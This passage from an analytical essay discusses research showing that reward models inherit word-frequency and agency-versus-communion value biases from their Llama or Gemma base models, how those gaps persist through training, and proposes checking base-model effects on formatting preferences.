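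Evidence from two models is anecdotal, and the statistics for all ten were mixed. The base model alone explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. But when Christian and colleagues also included how close the two models were in a benchmark ranking, the base model had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the ranking.

Christian and colleagues also found that most of the reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words tend to be common, which could explain this preference when the models were asked for the best thing ever, but not when they were asked for the worst. After adjusting for how positive each word was, eight of the ten models still favoured common words as answers to the "worst thing" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference carried over from pre-training,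 where common words are more probable. A forecaster who saw only the preference pairs would have had no reason to look for it.

A much stronger follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skill, freedom) and with communion (love, family, friendship). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

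They then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ as the answer and Llama gives it probability $q$, their measure of the difference is

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The logarithms measure how much more likely the word is under Llama. Multiplying by the average probability keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to produce. For example, a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.63, while a word with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00006 scores almost zero, although both are six times as likely under Llama. Of all the tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest.

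A developer could compute this before training a reward model. Christian and colleagues computed it after seeing the reward models' preferences, so at that point it explained a known result. They then trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with the same preference data and settings, and the difference appeared again. The forecast could have failed in this second test, unlike the forecasts in the scoring table.

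The gap was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. Training on roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

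The Rescorla-Wagner rule suggests one reason why such a gap might last. The earlier calculations started every cue at zero, but suppose two equally salient, redundant cues start at 40 and 0. The error is 60, the cues share it equally, and they end at 70 and 30. An animal that started with 0 and 40 would end with 30 and 70. Both animals predict the reward perfectly, so learning stops and the 40-point difference between the cues remains. Only trials that separate the cues can remove it. Few preference pairs are likely to contrast love with freedom, so training may produce little error to correct such a leaning. This is only an analogy, because the layer that produces the score is new and can't start with learned preferences. Christian and colleagues say it remains unclear exactly how the values pass from one model to the other.

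A forecast from the pre-trained model will also miss whatever later training adds. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that fine-tuning the language model Olmo raised its proportion of biased prompts from 17.8% to 35.8%. Biases that persisted when the prompt was reworded were more likely to match an answer the pre-trained model already preferred, while more fragile biases more often came from fine-tuning. The study didn't cover reward models, but if they behave similarly, measurements of the pre-trained model should best predict the preferences that are hardest to remove.

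This work also affects the scoring of the five features. Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used appear to be the pair trained on more than 630,000 preferences, most of them from a different mixture of datasets used before the final training on Skywork. If so, the figures of 65.5% and 54.4% describe only the last part of those two models' training data, and the "measured" entries in the table are less reliable than they look.

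Averaging over the four models may also hide differences, as averaging over types of stereotype did in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Leading reward models in that study favoured responses that went against stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypical ones about gender and profession, so their overall bias came out near zero.

The love-and-freedom measurements imply a forecast about structure that nobody seems to have tested. The token with the lowest score, which Gemma favoured most over Llama, was the pair of asterisks that opens bold text, rather than "Love". If reward models inherit this tendency too, those built on Gemma should favour formatted responses more than those built on Llama, even after training on identical pairs. A tendency to put a one-word answer in bold may have little to do with lists. But Bharadwaj and colleagues already have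 scores from two reward models built on each base model, so a quick first check would be to report the 89.5% separately for each base model.
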